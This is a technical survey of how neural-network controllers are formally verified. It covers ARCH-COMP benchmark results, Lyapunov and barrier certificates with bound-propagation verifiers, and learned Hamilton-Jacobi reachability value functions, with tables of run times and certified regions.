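In 2022 each team used its own computer. CORA ran on a Windows machine with a laptop processor, and POLAR ran on an Apple M1. All tools have run on shared hardware since 2023, so the fall from 358 to 33 seconds measures progress better than the fall from 3,943 seconds. Most of the improvement since 2023 came between 2024 and 2025, when CORA became seven times as fast on this problem. The CORA team adjusted the tool's settings for every problem in 2025, which probably explains much of the gain.

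CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA in 2026. It split the initial set into 1,024 pieces by dividing each of the three positions into eight parts and one of the velocities into two. Its run time has hardly changed in three years.

JuliaReach has never verified the full problem. In every round since 2022, it has succeeded only when the six varying states start within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4, taking 10 to 14 seconds. Simulations suggest that the controller works from the whole initial set, so the difficulty is the tool's precision.

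GoTube, which took part in 2024, needed only 7.9 seconds for the full initial set. It builds a tube around the runs by solving optimisation problems, and errors do not accumulate from one time step to the next. But its guarantee is statistical, with 90 per cent confidence. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, call its results impressive but warn that it may be unfair to compare them with those of the sound tools.

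The quadrotor is somewhat easier than its 12 states suggest. One of them, the rate of turning about the vertical axis, never changes. Its equation is

x₁₂′ = (J_x − J_y)/J_z · x₁₀x₁₁ + τ/J_z,

and the problem sets J_x = J_y and τ = 0. Since x₁₂ also starts at zero, it stays there, so only 11 states actually vary during a run.

The three positions are also simpler than the other states because none of them appears on the right-hand side of the plant's equations. They affect the motion only through the network's commands, so splitting the ranges of the two horizontal positions, as CROWN-Reach does, can tighten only the bounds on the network. The requirement limits only one of the 12 states, the altitude.

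### Proofs and failures in 2026

The next table gives the 2026 run times in seconds for the main problems that have a proof, and for the docking problem. "Smaller set" means the tool succeeded only after its team reduced the initial set.

| Problem | States | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
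| Double pendulum | 4 | 50 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| TORA, ReLU network | 4 | 300 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | unknown | no result | smaller set |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
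| Rotating body | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | smaller set |

Neither the number of states nor the number of neurons predicts these times well. CORA verified the quadrotor in half a minute but could neither verify nor falsify the double pendulum, which has a third as many states and about a quarter as many neurons. CROWN-Reach verified the double pendulum after splitting its initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so after splitting it into 72.

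The airplane also has 12 states, and its network is larger than the quadrotor's, with 220 hidden neurons and six outputs. The controller must keep the sideways position and three angles within limits for two seconds. Six of the states can start at a range of values, and if all six start at their highest, the airplane drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. In 2026, three tools refuted the requirement, taking two to seven seconds.

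A tool can start a refutation from a single point, so the set it computes stays very small. The airplane therefore shows that the tools can handle its equations and network, but it does not add to the record for proofs.

The largest network with a proof controls the unicycle and has 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, with 3,502 parameters. The largest without one controls the docking spacecraft. It has almost the same number of neurons, 512, but they are in two layers of 256, which gives it about 67,600 parameters, not counting the layers that scale its inputs and outputs.

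The initial sets also differ greatly in size. The unicycle starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its angle and speed each known to within 0.01. The spacecraft may start anywhere in a square 36 metres wide, with each velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the docking problem's difficulty on its requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The plant itself is linear. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft's speed must not exceed

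0.2 + 0.002054 × its distance from the target.

At one corner of the initial set, the spacecraft starts less than 2 per cent below the speed limit. Its position there is 70 metres in both directions, which puts it at a distance of 99 metres, where the limit is 0.403 metres per second. With both velocities at 0.28, its speed is 0.396. Even a slight over-approximation would make this start look unsafe.

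JuliaReach's results support this explanation. It verified the controller for the full range of positions after its team halved the range of velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 and cut the volume of the starting set to a quarter of the original. In 2022 and 2023, JuliaReach could handle only about four millionths of the original volume, with positions between 87 and 89 metres and velocities within ±0.01. The tool has therefore made progress on this problem since 2023, though the table of solved instances does not show it.

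The cart-pole benchmark, in which a network balances a pole on a cart, has only four state variables, but no sound tool has verified it for the full initial set. The network gives a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control steps, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. In the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation rate must all be within ±0.001. CORA verified this in 227 seconds with each initial range reduced to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

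The organisers suspect that the frequent control steps make the problem hard to verify, since every pass through the network can add error. A long horizon can evidently be a bigger obstacle than a large plant. GoTube, whose errors do not build up in this way, verified the full problem in 2024 at its 90 per cent confidence level.

The two navigation networks steer the same robot past an obstacle and have the same number of neurons, but they were trained differently. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which makes it react less sharply to small changes in its input.

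The two controllers have the same number of states and neurons, but the first was harder for all three tools to verify. CORA verified the second network in 2.3 seconds and took about 180 times as long for the first. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. JuliaReach verified only the second.

### Progress on a fixed list of problems

The competition can only measure progress up to the size of its own problems, so its results cannot show whether a tool could handle 20 states or 5,000 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks "fairly simple", with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, though the largest has 512 neurons. The 2022, 2024 and 2025 reports contain nearly the same remark. The organisers now want harder problems with larger networks and richer plants.

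They have kept the same 12 problems since 2024 so that results remain comparable from year to year. In 2025 the only new success by a returning tool was CORA's proof for the standard navigation network, which CROWN-Reach had already verified. In 2026 the set of solved instances was essentially unchanged, and the most notable difference was in JuliaReach's speed:

| Problem | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
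| Single pendulum | 14 s | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle | 37 s | 16 s | 7 s |
| TORA, ReLU network | 184 s | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum | 1,520 s | 2,399 s | 825 s |

The JuliaReach team rewrote its Taylor-model libraries after changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Some of the gain over 2025 may therefore be recovered speed. On the double pendulum, the 2026 version is 2.9 times as fast as the 2025 version but only 1.8 times as fast as the 2024 version.

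These results also depend on expert tuning. Teams know the problems in advance and choose settings for each one, such as the order of the polynomials, the size of the time steps and the number of pieces. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an additional comparison on unseen problems, with no tuning allowed. An engineer might well find a new controller of the same size harder to verify than the competition results suggest.

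CLIPPER, a tool from September 2026, applies branch-and-bound jointly to the plant and the network, whereas CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and then bounds the plant and the network with different methods. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances in its evaluation but not the quadrotor, so it does not raise the 12-state record.

Its results are not directly comparable with the competition's because it works in discrete time. A discrete-time proof covers a plant that jumps from one step to the next, so it does not establish what happens between steps. The jumps can also differ from the continuous motion, as they did for the cart with the rotating weight. For example, if an object accelerates from rest at 1 metre per second squared, the Euler rule with 0.1-second steps puts it 0.05 metres short after one second. That error is nearly as large as the 0.06 metres by which the quadrotor's altitude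 is allowed to differ from its target.

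## Lyapunov and barrier certificates for neural controllers since 2019

The competition's proofs cover a fixed number of control steps, 50 for the quadrotor. A certificate can cover unlimited time because the verifier checks an inequality at every state in a region instead of following the system step by step. So far, certificates have worked for smaller systems. Researchers have proved stability for a six-state quadrotor whose neural controller has 16 hidden neurons, while the competition's quadrotor has 12 states and a controller with 192 hidden neurons.

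### Inequalities in place of runs

In continuous time, the closed loop is x′ = f(x), where f includes the controller. Along any trajectory, a function V changes at the rate ∇V(x) · f(x), which depends only on the current state. For a Lyapunov function, this rate must be negative throughout a region except at the equilibrium. This condition guarantees that every trajectory that stays in the region converges to the equilibrium, and it can be checked without computing any trajectories.

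Staying in the region needs its own check, since a run can leave through the side of a box while V is still falling. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, certify the part of a box B where V is below some level ρ. In discrete time, their condition for every state x in B is:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state lies in B and V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

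Here κ is a small positive constant that sets a minimum rate of decay. A run that starts in the box B with V below ρ stays in the box, and V stays below ρ, so the condition applies at every later step. In continuous time, the verifier checks instead that the motion does not point outwards where the certified region touches a face of the box.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified the largest set V < c that fits inside it. In a two-state example from Yang and colleagues, each step multiplies the state by 0.9, V is the squared distance from the origin, and the box B is the square from −1 to 1. No run that starts in the square leaves it, so the new condition certifies the whole square. The older method certifies only the largest circle inside it, which has 79 per cent of the area. The older condition is a bigger problem in higher dimensions, because it has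 to hold even in corners of the box from which the loop is not stable. When Yang and colleagues trained controllers for the six-state quadrotor with that condition, a search always found violations.

A barrier function h is positive inside the set that it certifies and zero on the edge. The condition is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive constant α. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. After a time t it is still at least h(x₀)e^(−αt), where x₀ is the starting state, so a run that starts inside never gets out. The condition does not mention a rest point and gives no information about where the plant ends up.

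A candidate Lyapunov function V or barrier function h can come from any source, since only the check has to be sound. Most researchers train V together with the controller. They search for states that violate the inequality and continue training on those states until the search finds none. In LLM2Cert (October 2026), a language model proposes the certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

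### Checking and splitting one box

Take a plant with two states, p and q, and a controller with two neurons:

p′ = q − p, q′ = u, u = ReLU(−q) − ReLU(q).

The network computes u = −q. With V = (p² + q²)/2, V falls at the rate

p² − pq + q²,

and the verifier has to show that this is positive. Consider the box where p and q both lie between 1 and 3. Neither neuron's input changes sign there, so the network is exactly linear and all the difficulty comes from the squares and the product. The true minimum is 1, at the corner p = q = 1.

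A tool that bounds each term separately finds that p² and q² are at least 1 and pq is at most 9, which gives a lower bound of −7. Linear bounds do better:

p² ≥ 4p − 4, q² ≥ 4q − 4, pq ≤ 2p + 2q − 3.

Together they give a lower bound of 2p + 2q − 5 on the rate at which V falls. This bound is −1 at the corner, so the result is still inconclusive. Halving both sides gives four squares, and the tool computes new lines for each.

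| p | q | Bound from separate ranges | Bound from lines | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | −1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 4 |

The lines now prove all four squares, while separate ranges prove none of them and would need further cuts.

Splitting cannot verify a box that touches the rest point. For a square from 0 to s, the same kind of lines gives a lower bound of −s²/2 at the corner, which is negative for every s > 0. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the rest point, and a careful statement of the result has to include what happens there.

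Before splitting any boxes, the network verifier α,β-CROWN runs a gradient search for a counterexample. It then usually splits a box along one dimension at a time. According to the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, it often picks the dimension with the largest product of box width and linear-bound slope, since splitting there could improve the bound most. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

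### Satisfiability and mixed-integer solvers

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), by Chang, Roohi and Gao, used a satisfiability solver to find violations of the Lyapunov conditions during training and to prove that none remained. Such solvers, including dReal, accept nonlinear functions like the sine but do not exploit a network's layered structure. Yang and colleagues write that the method worked poorly beyond two dimensions and that other users had reported errors in it.

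One of the errors affects the guarantee itself. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, examined the published code for a vehicle that follows a curved path. The code sets the steering command to zero when the vehicle is on the path, but a vehicle on a curve has to keep steering. The target is therefore not an equilibrium of the closed loop, and the claim that the vehicle converges to it is false. They found the same fault in a 2024 method, whose controller for a simple two-state plant outputs 0.37 at the target when the correct command is 0. A check that leaves out the neighbourhood of the target cannot detect this fault. Their own controller formula avoids it by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct command.

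In the same study, the satisfiability solver dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours on six problems with two states each, while α,β-CROWN took three or four seconds. dReal returned no answer for a four-state cart-pole.

Dai, Landry and colleagues used mixed-integer programming in 2021. The method handles ReLU-type networks exactly and scales better, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but it requires a piecewise linear approximation of the plant. A later mixed-integer method, DITL (2023), produced verified controllers for the cart-pole.

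DITL's developers also reported a result for a six-state vertical-takeoff aircraft. The theorem behind the method was sound, but the code checked the wrong region. It skipped every state in which any of the six values was within 0.1 of the target, when it should have skipped only those in which all six were. Since each value ranges from −1 to 1, the code covered only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the box. The developers corrected the code in December 2023, and Yang and colleagues found that the new version could not complete training for the aircraft.

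### Bound propagation on GPUs

Yang and colleagues find counterexamples during training with a fast gradient search and use a solver, α,β-CROWN, only to check the finished controller. They also penalize large weights, which keeps the networks' outputs from changing sharply and makes their bounds tighter. On DITL's own cart-pole controller, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds, compared with 448 for the mixed-integer method. The table lists the controllers that Yang and colleagues trained and verified themselves.

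| System | Dimensions of the check | Controller layers | Observer layers | Form of V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | – | network (16, 16, 8) | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | – | network (16, 16, 8) | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8, 8 | – | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

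The planar quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has two rotors. Its controller has six inputs, two outputs and 146 parameters, compared with 9,347 parameters for the competition's quadrotor. The box is large, reaching 0.75 metres from the target in both directions and including tilts up to 90 degrees, speeds up to 4 metres per second along each axis and rotation rates up to 3 radians per second. The competition's quadrotor always starts level and without rotation. The certified region covers only part of the box, and the proof is in discrete time.

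In the last two systems the controller does not receive the whole state. A separate network, the observer, estimates it from the sensor readings, and the check has to include the error in each estimate as an additional variable, which doubles the dimension. The lidar quadrotor's eight dimensions are four plant states and four errors, so by plant states alone it ranks below the six-state quadrotor, even though it took eight times as long to verify. It has to hold a constant height using the distance to the ground along six rays, each capped at 5 metres. The box is small, with heights within 10 centimetres of the target and height estimates off by at most 5 centimetres. Yang and colleagues describe these two results as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that work from partial measurements.

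CT-BaB, a method that Shi, Li and colleagues published later in 2024, uses the verifier's bounds during training. α,β-CROWN computes these bounds with ordinary matrix operations, so a training algorithm can compute how each weight affects them. The method keeps a list of boxes that together cover the region, adjusts the weights to push the lower bound on each box above zero, and splits any box where this fails. This improves the bound that the verifier will later compute, whereas ordinary training on counterexamples improves the inequality at individual states. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that a planar quadrotor controller trained with CT-BaB was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

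### From training to proof in 2025

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues addresses the size of the certified region. It builds on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a Lyapunov function whose level 1 is exactly the boundary of the region of attraction, the set of all starts from which the loop converges. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs over the whole future of a run that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the run is from the target over time. If it stays finite, W is below 1, and for starts outside the region of attraction W is defined as 1.

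The algorithm first trains V to resemble W, choosing states on both sides of the estimated boundary and enlarging the box whenever converging runs travel beyond it. It then searches for violations and removes them. After training, the verifier tries to prove that V decreases wherever its value is between a low level c₁ and a high level c₂. If it succeeds, every run that starts below c₂ enters the set below c₁ in finite time and stays there. This guarantee is slightly weaker than convergence to the target, but for the cart-pole the set below c₁ is only 0.003 per cent of the certified region. If the verifier finds a violation near either level, it moves that level to exclude the violation, and every box it has already proved remains valid. Yang and colleagues had to repeat the whole check for each level they tried.

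| Plant | States | Training | Proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small problems | 2 | 15 to 51 min | 3 to 4 s | proof that runs enter the inner set |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.1 h | 21 h | proof that runs enter the inner set |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 4.9 h | 58 h | proof that runs starting with V ≤ 0.2 keep V ≤ 0.2 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 4.8 h | none | gradient search found no violation |
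| Ducted fan | 6 | 5.1 h | none | gradient search found no violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1.3 h | none | over a million sampled runs converged |

For the planar quadrotor, the verifier checked only a thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Since V decreases throughout the shell, no trajectory can cross it from the inside. The proof doesn't cover states further in, so a trajectory might circle there forever without approaching the target. The result therefore guarantees safety, as a barrier function does, but not stability.

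Yang and colleagues needed only 1.1 hours to prove full stability for the same type of quadrotor. One reason is that their discrete-time check compares the value of V at two states. A continuous-time check has to bound the product of V's gradient and the plant's motion, and linear bounds on products are loose. Yang and colleagues also used a simple quadratic for V, while the 2025 work used a network. They verified a much smaller box, too. By the end of one training run, the 2025 box for this plant had about 1.6 million times the volume of the 2024 one.

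The table makes the 12-state quadrotor look closer to a proof than it is. Even after a long second stage, the gradient search often still found states that violate the inequality. In those cases V is not a valid Lyapunov function, so a faster verifier would not help. The controller may still be stable. If a million runs from independently drawn starts all converge, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that fewer than seven in a million starts drawn the same way fail.

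Convergence in simulation was a poor indication that a controller was close to being verified. When Li and colleagues skipped the second stage for the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, the controllers from every training run passed the simulation test, but none passed the gradient search. When they used only the second stage, the controllers failed even in simulation.

The certified region for the cart-pole has grown while the state dimension has stayed at four. The region's average volume is 0.021 with DITL and 306 with the two-stage method, about 15,000 times as large. CT-BaB reached 0.93 in the one training run out of five that succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because the two older methods use discrete time.

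### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

All these controllers learned together with their certificates. An engineer who already has a trained policy has to find a certificate that fits it, which is harder, because a good policy may let V rise for a while. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth before it can get upright. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore relax the inequality. If x₁ to x_M are the next M states after x₀, they require

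(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x₀),

where the weights σ are not negative and average at least 1. V may rise at some steps, but it has to be below its starting value at one or more of the next M.

A scalar example shows how much this can help. The plant's next state is 2x + u, and the controller minimises a cost discounted by a factor γ per step. The loop is stable whenever γ exceeds 1/3. A standard construction, which adds a quadratic term to the controller's cost function, proves stability only for γ above 0.81. Allowing two steps lowers this to 0.62, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3. The gap comes from the construction, since V = x² would prove stability for any stable loop of this kind.

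Long and colleagues built certificates for policies from three reinforcement learning algorithms, with M = 15 for a pendulum and M = 20 for a cart-pole. They left out one algorithm's cart-pole policy because it failed from some starting states. The inequality held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum and all million sampled for the cart-pole, excluding a small ball around the target. This is statistical evidence, and the paper contains no proof for these policies.

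They used α,β-CROWN to formally verify only much smaller controllers, which they trained jointly with V. The pendulum and path-following controllers each have four hidden layers of eight neurons, and the planar quadrotor controller has two. Yang and colleagues used the same network shapes. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

| System | States | Hidden neurons | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
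|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 32 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The relaxed inequality doubles the pendulum's region but enlarges the quadrotor's by only a tenth, to about 4 per cent of the box. It also takes longer to verify, because the expression contains one copy of the loop for each step. Long and colleagues fixed the weights σ in advance for these proofs and say that verifying larger policies with learned weights is too demanding for existing tools.

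Volumes from different groups are hard to compare. For the same planar quadrotor and thrust limits, the Zubov study by Li and colleagues reran Yang's method and reports an average volume of 2.3, which it checked only with a gradient search. The one-step result of Long and colleagues is more than 40 times as large, so tuning and luck in training evidently matter a great deal.

### Barrier functions as large networks

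Verifiers have handled much larger networks when the network is the certificate rather than the controller. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check control barrier functions, whose inequality has to hold only for the best available command in each state. A proof shows that some permitted command always keeps the plant inside the set. As with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a supervising program can then override a learned controller of any size, but the proof doesn't cover how the controller behaves without the supervisor.

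Their method computes linear bounds on the barrier network and its slopes, and combines these with linear bounds on the plant. It divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes, and splits each undecided simplex across its longest edge. They chose simplices because the inequality mixes several state variables, which makes cuts along single axes less effective. The next table lists all their checks, which ran on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card.

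| Hidden layers of the barrier network | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

The largest network has 512 hidden neurons, as many as the competition's docking controller, but a network with 128 neurons was the hardest to verify, needing 330 times as many regions. Each region takes longer to check in a larger network, about 16 milliseconds with 512 neurons compared with less than one with 128. The number of regions depends more on the plant and on how narrowly the inequality holds than on the network's size. Vertovec and colleagues found that most of the splitting occurred where the inequality was nearly violated or the barrier function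 was close to zero.

### Disturbances and contraction

The inequalities above assume that the plant follows its equations exactly. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a version for a disturbance w, such as wind:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures the strength of the disturbance and never exceeds some limit v. If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v at the next step. This is no more than ρ as long as v ≤ κρ, so the run stays in the region. A controller that reduces V quickly can therefore tolerate more wind. The verifier has to search over the disturbance as well as the state, and each component of w adds a dimension to the box.

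A contraction certificate proves that runs from different starts approach each other. This is useful when a controller follows a moving target and has no fixed rest point. In place of V, it uses a matrix M(x) that defines how to measure short distances near the state x. Tools had usually stated the condition as a matrix inequality, which a verifier for single numbers cannot easily check. A 2025 result, which the tutorial restates, replaces it with a condition on pairs of nearby states x and x + δ:

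Δᵀ M(f(x)) Δ ≤ r² δᵀ M(x) δ, with Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) and r < 1.

Here f(x) is the state that follows x, so each step shrinks the measured distance by at least the factor r. This form requires only that the closed loop is continuous, so it suits ReLU controllers, whose slopes can change abruptly. Verification first requires a region that no run leaves, which a Lyapunov function can provide. The verifier must then search over x and δ together, so a plant with six states requires a twelve-dimensional check.

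## Value functions learned by neural networks since 2020

A neural network can replace the table used in a Hamilton–Jacobi computation, which becomes too large at about six state variables. The network takes a state and a time horizon and estimates the value V, whose sign shows whether the plant can still avoid failure. Researchers have trained such networks for systems with up to 80 state variables but have proved the resulting safe sets correct only for much smaller systems.

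### DeepReach

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) used a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, or 1,536 in total. For a plant with ten states, the network has 531,969 parameters, which take up about 2 MB, and each additional state adds 512 weights. Storing a ten-state value function on a grid with only 25 points per axis would require 9.5 × 10¹³ values.

Training needs no known values of V except at horizon zero, where V equals l, the signed distance to the failure set. At any other point, a program can compute the slopes of the network and insert them into the Hamilton–Jacobi condition. The amount by which the result differs from zero is the residual. The loss is

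|V(x, 0) − l(x)| + λ · |min{ −∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V(x, t) }|,

where λ balances the two terms. The residual alone would not be enough, because V could be the same very low number everywhere and still satisfy the condition.

Bansal and Tomlin first train the network at horizon zero for 10,000 to 60,000 iterations. They then lengthen the horizon gradually over another 100,000 iterations, drawing about 65,000 random states at each iteration, so that correct values spread from short horizons to long ones.

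The neurons apply a sine function instead of a ReLU. The loss and the safe command both depend on the slopes of V, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant on each piece. In a test with three state variables, networks with ReLU, hyperbolic tangent or sigmoid neurons had errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

| System | States | Training time |
|---|---|---|
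| One vehicle pursuing another, relative coordinates | 3 | 16 hours |
| The same, absolute coordinates | 6 | 17 hours |
| One vehicle pursuing two others | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours |

In the three-state problem, the network misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume. It was about as accurate on the six-state version, but that is the same game, and the value function V still depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other. In the nine-state problem, moving or turning all three vehicles together also leaves V unchanged, so V effectively depends on six dimensions. The ten-state problem has no such symmetry because the road is fixed.

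Bansal and Tomlin conclude that the amount of computation depends on how complicated the value function is, and not directly on the number of state variables. They do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in computation in general.

### Successors with up to 80 states

The residual can be too weak a training signal in higher dimensions. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore adds approximate values of V, which a planning algorithm obtains by simulating the plant under sampled commands. One of its test problems, a quadrotor with 13 states, has become a common benchmark. Four of the states describe the orientation, and their squares must add up to 1, so only 12 are independent, as many as in the competition's quadrotor.

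Two methods from 2026 train V without using its slopes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, replace the Hamilton–Jacobi condition by

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), (1 − β) V(x, t − Δ) + β max over u of V(x + δ f(x, u), t) }, with β = Δ/(Δ + δ).

Here Δ is a small step in the horizon and δ is a small step along the plant's motion. The values for the shorter horizon t − Δ are already known, so the only unknown is V at horizon t. Substituting a guess for V into the right side of the equation gives a better guess on the left, because each substitution shrinks the error by at least the factor β. When Δ and δ are equal, the error at least halves each time. A neural network can only approximate each update, but the training target is more stable than a residual. Lee and colleagues applied the method to the 13-state quadrotor and a 40-state system, and found it less sensitive to the learning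 rate than residual-based methods.

The largest system so far has 80 states and consists of one uncontrollable "publisher" and 79 controllable "subscribers". Its exact solution is known because it splits into smaller parts. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a separate network for each section of the horizon. They find good commands by setting each command to its upper and lower limit in turn and comparing V at the resulting states. The network classified 2.1 per cent of the states that fail as safe, about the same as the 2025 method on the same system.

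The 80-state result shows that a network can represent a value function of that size, but the system's structure makes the result a poor guide to what is possible for an 80-state robot. The 13-state quadrotor is a harder test. Feng and colleagues had it fly through a gate, and their safe set passed a statistical test on 3.65 per cent of the state space, while no part of the set from the 2025 method passed. The percentage is small partly because the quadrotor will fail from most random starting states whatever the controller does.

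Feng and colleagues also trained a value function for a racing car. The function has more than 16,000 inputs (not states), nearly all of them pixels in an overhead picture of the track.

### Why a small residual does not prove safety

The braking car from the section on grids shows how a network with a small residual can be wrong. The car's true value function over a long horizon is V = p − v²/8. Suppose one network has learned p − v²/8.2 and another p − v²/7.8. At 10 m/s, they compare as follows.

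| Learned function | Size of residual | Value 12.3 m from the wall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p − v²/8.2 | 0.24 | +0.1 | dangerous |
| p − v²/7.8 | 0.26 | −0.5 | harmless |

The true value at this point is −0.2, so the state is unsafe. The network with the dangerous error has the smaller residual, so training would select it. The loss does not depend on the sign of the residual, although only one sign makes V too high.

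Residuals also add up along a run. The dangerous network's residual is 2.4 per cent of the speed, which amounts to an error of 0.3 metres over the 12.5 metres needed to stop. More generally, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) prove in *ConDR* that if the learned V never exceeds l, and the residual in the dangerous direction is at most δ at every state and time, then V is at most δT too high for a horizon of T. Requiring V to be above δT instead of 0 would then make the safe set reliable. But training only evaluates the residual at a finite number of points, so it cannot establish a δ that holds everywhere.

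A learned safe set has to have two properties:

- Every state in the set meets the constraint. For vehicles, this means that none of them are already too close together.
- Some command can always keep the plant in the set, for as long as the horizon lasts. Otherwise the set may contain vehicles that are still apart but bound to collide.

The learned V has both properties if l − V and −∂V/∂t + H are never negative and V does not exceed l at horizon zero. The Hamilton–Jacobi condition does not have to hold with exact equality. A function that satisfies only these inequalities is never higher than the true V, so its safe set may be too small but contains no unsafe states.

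Givens and colleagues guarantee the constraint property by setting V = l(x) − t · s(x, t), where s is a network output that is always positive, so V cannot exceed l. No such formula is available for the other inequality, so they train the network to satisfy it with a margin and add a penalty that stops it from classifying every state as unsafe. The next table compares their method, ConDR, with DeepReach. Violations are the share of sampled points where at least one inequality fails. Collisions are the share of simulated runs that end in a collision when the learned V is used as a safety override. These runs start from states that have not been confirmed safe.

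| System | States | Violations: DeepReach | Violations: ConDR | Collisions: no override | Collisions: DeepReach | Collisions: ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative | 3 | 25% | 1% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two vehicles, absolute | 6 | 52% | 3% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 49% | 3% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 49% | 3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

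DeepReach violates an inequality at about half of the points in the three larger systems, as expected if its errors were equally likely in either direction. On the quadrotor, its override prevented hardly any collisions.

Failure may have been unavoidable from some of these starts, but the override can also fail from safe states, because it takes its commands from the slopes of V. In the six-state game, Givens and colleagues started from states known to be safe and used a learned pursuer. The vehicles collided in 9.8 per cent of runs with DeepReach and 7.8 per cent with ConDR. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports collision rates from 0.10 to 13.2 per cent for DeepReach on a ten-state quadrotor, depending on the obstacle arrangement.

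Sampling can restore a statistical guarantee, but not a proof. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) raise the threshold on V until none of 75,683 random starting states with values above it leads to failure. For the nine-state vehicle problem, this removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set.

### Proofs about learned value functions

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, bound the residual at every state and time with dReal, the satisfiability solver that others have used for Lyapunov functions. If the error at horizon zero is at most ε₁ and the residual is at most ε₂ everywhere, the learned V differs from the true one by at most

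ε = ε₁ + ε₂T

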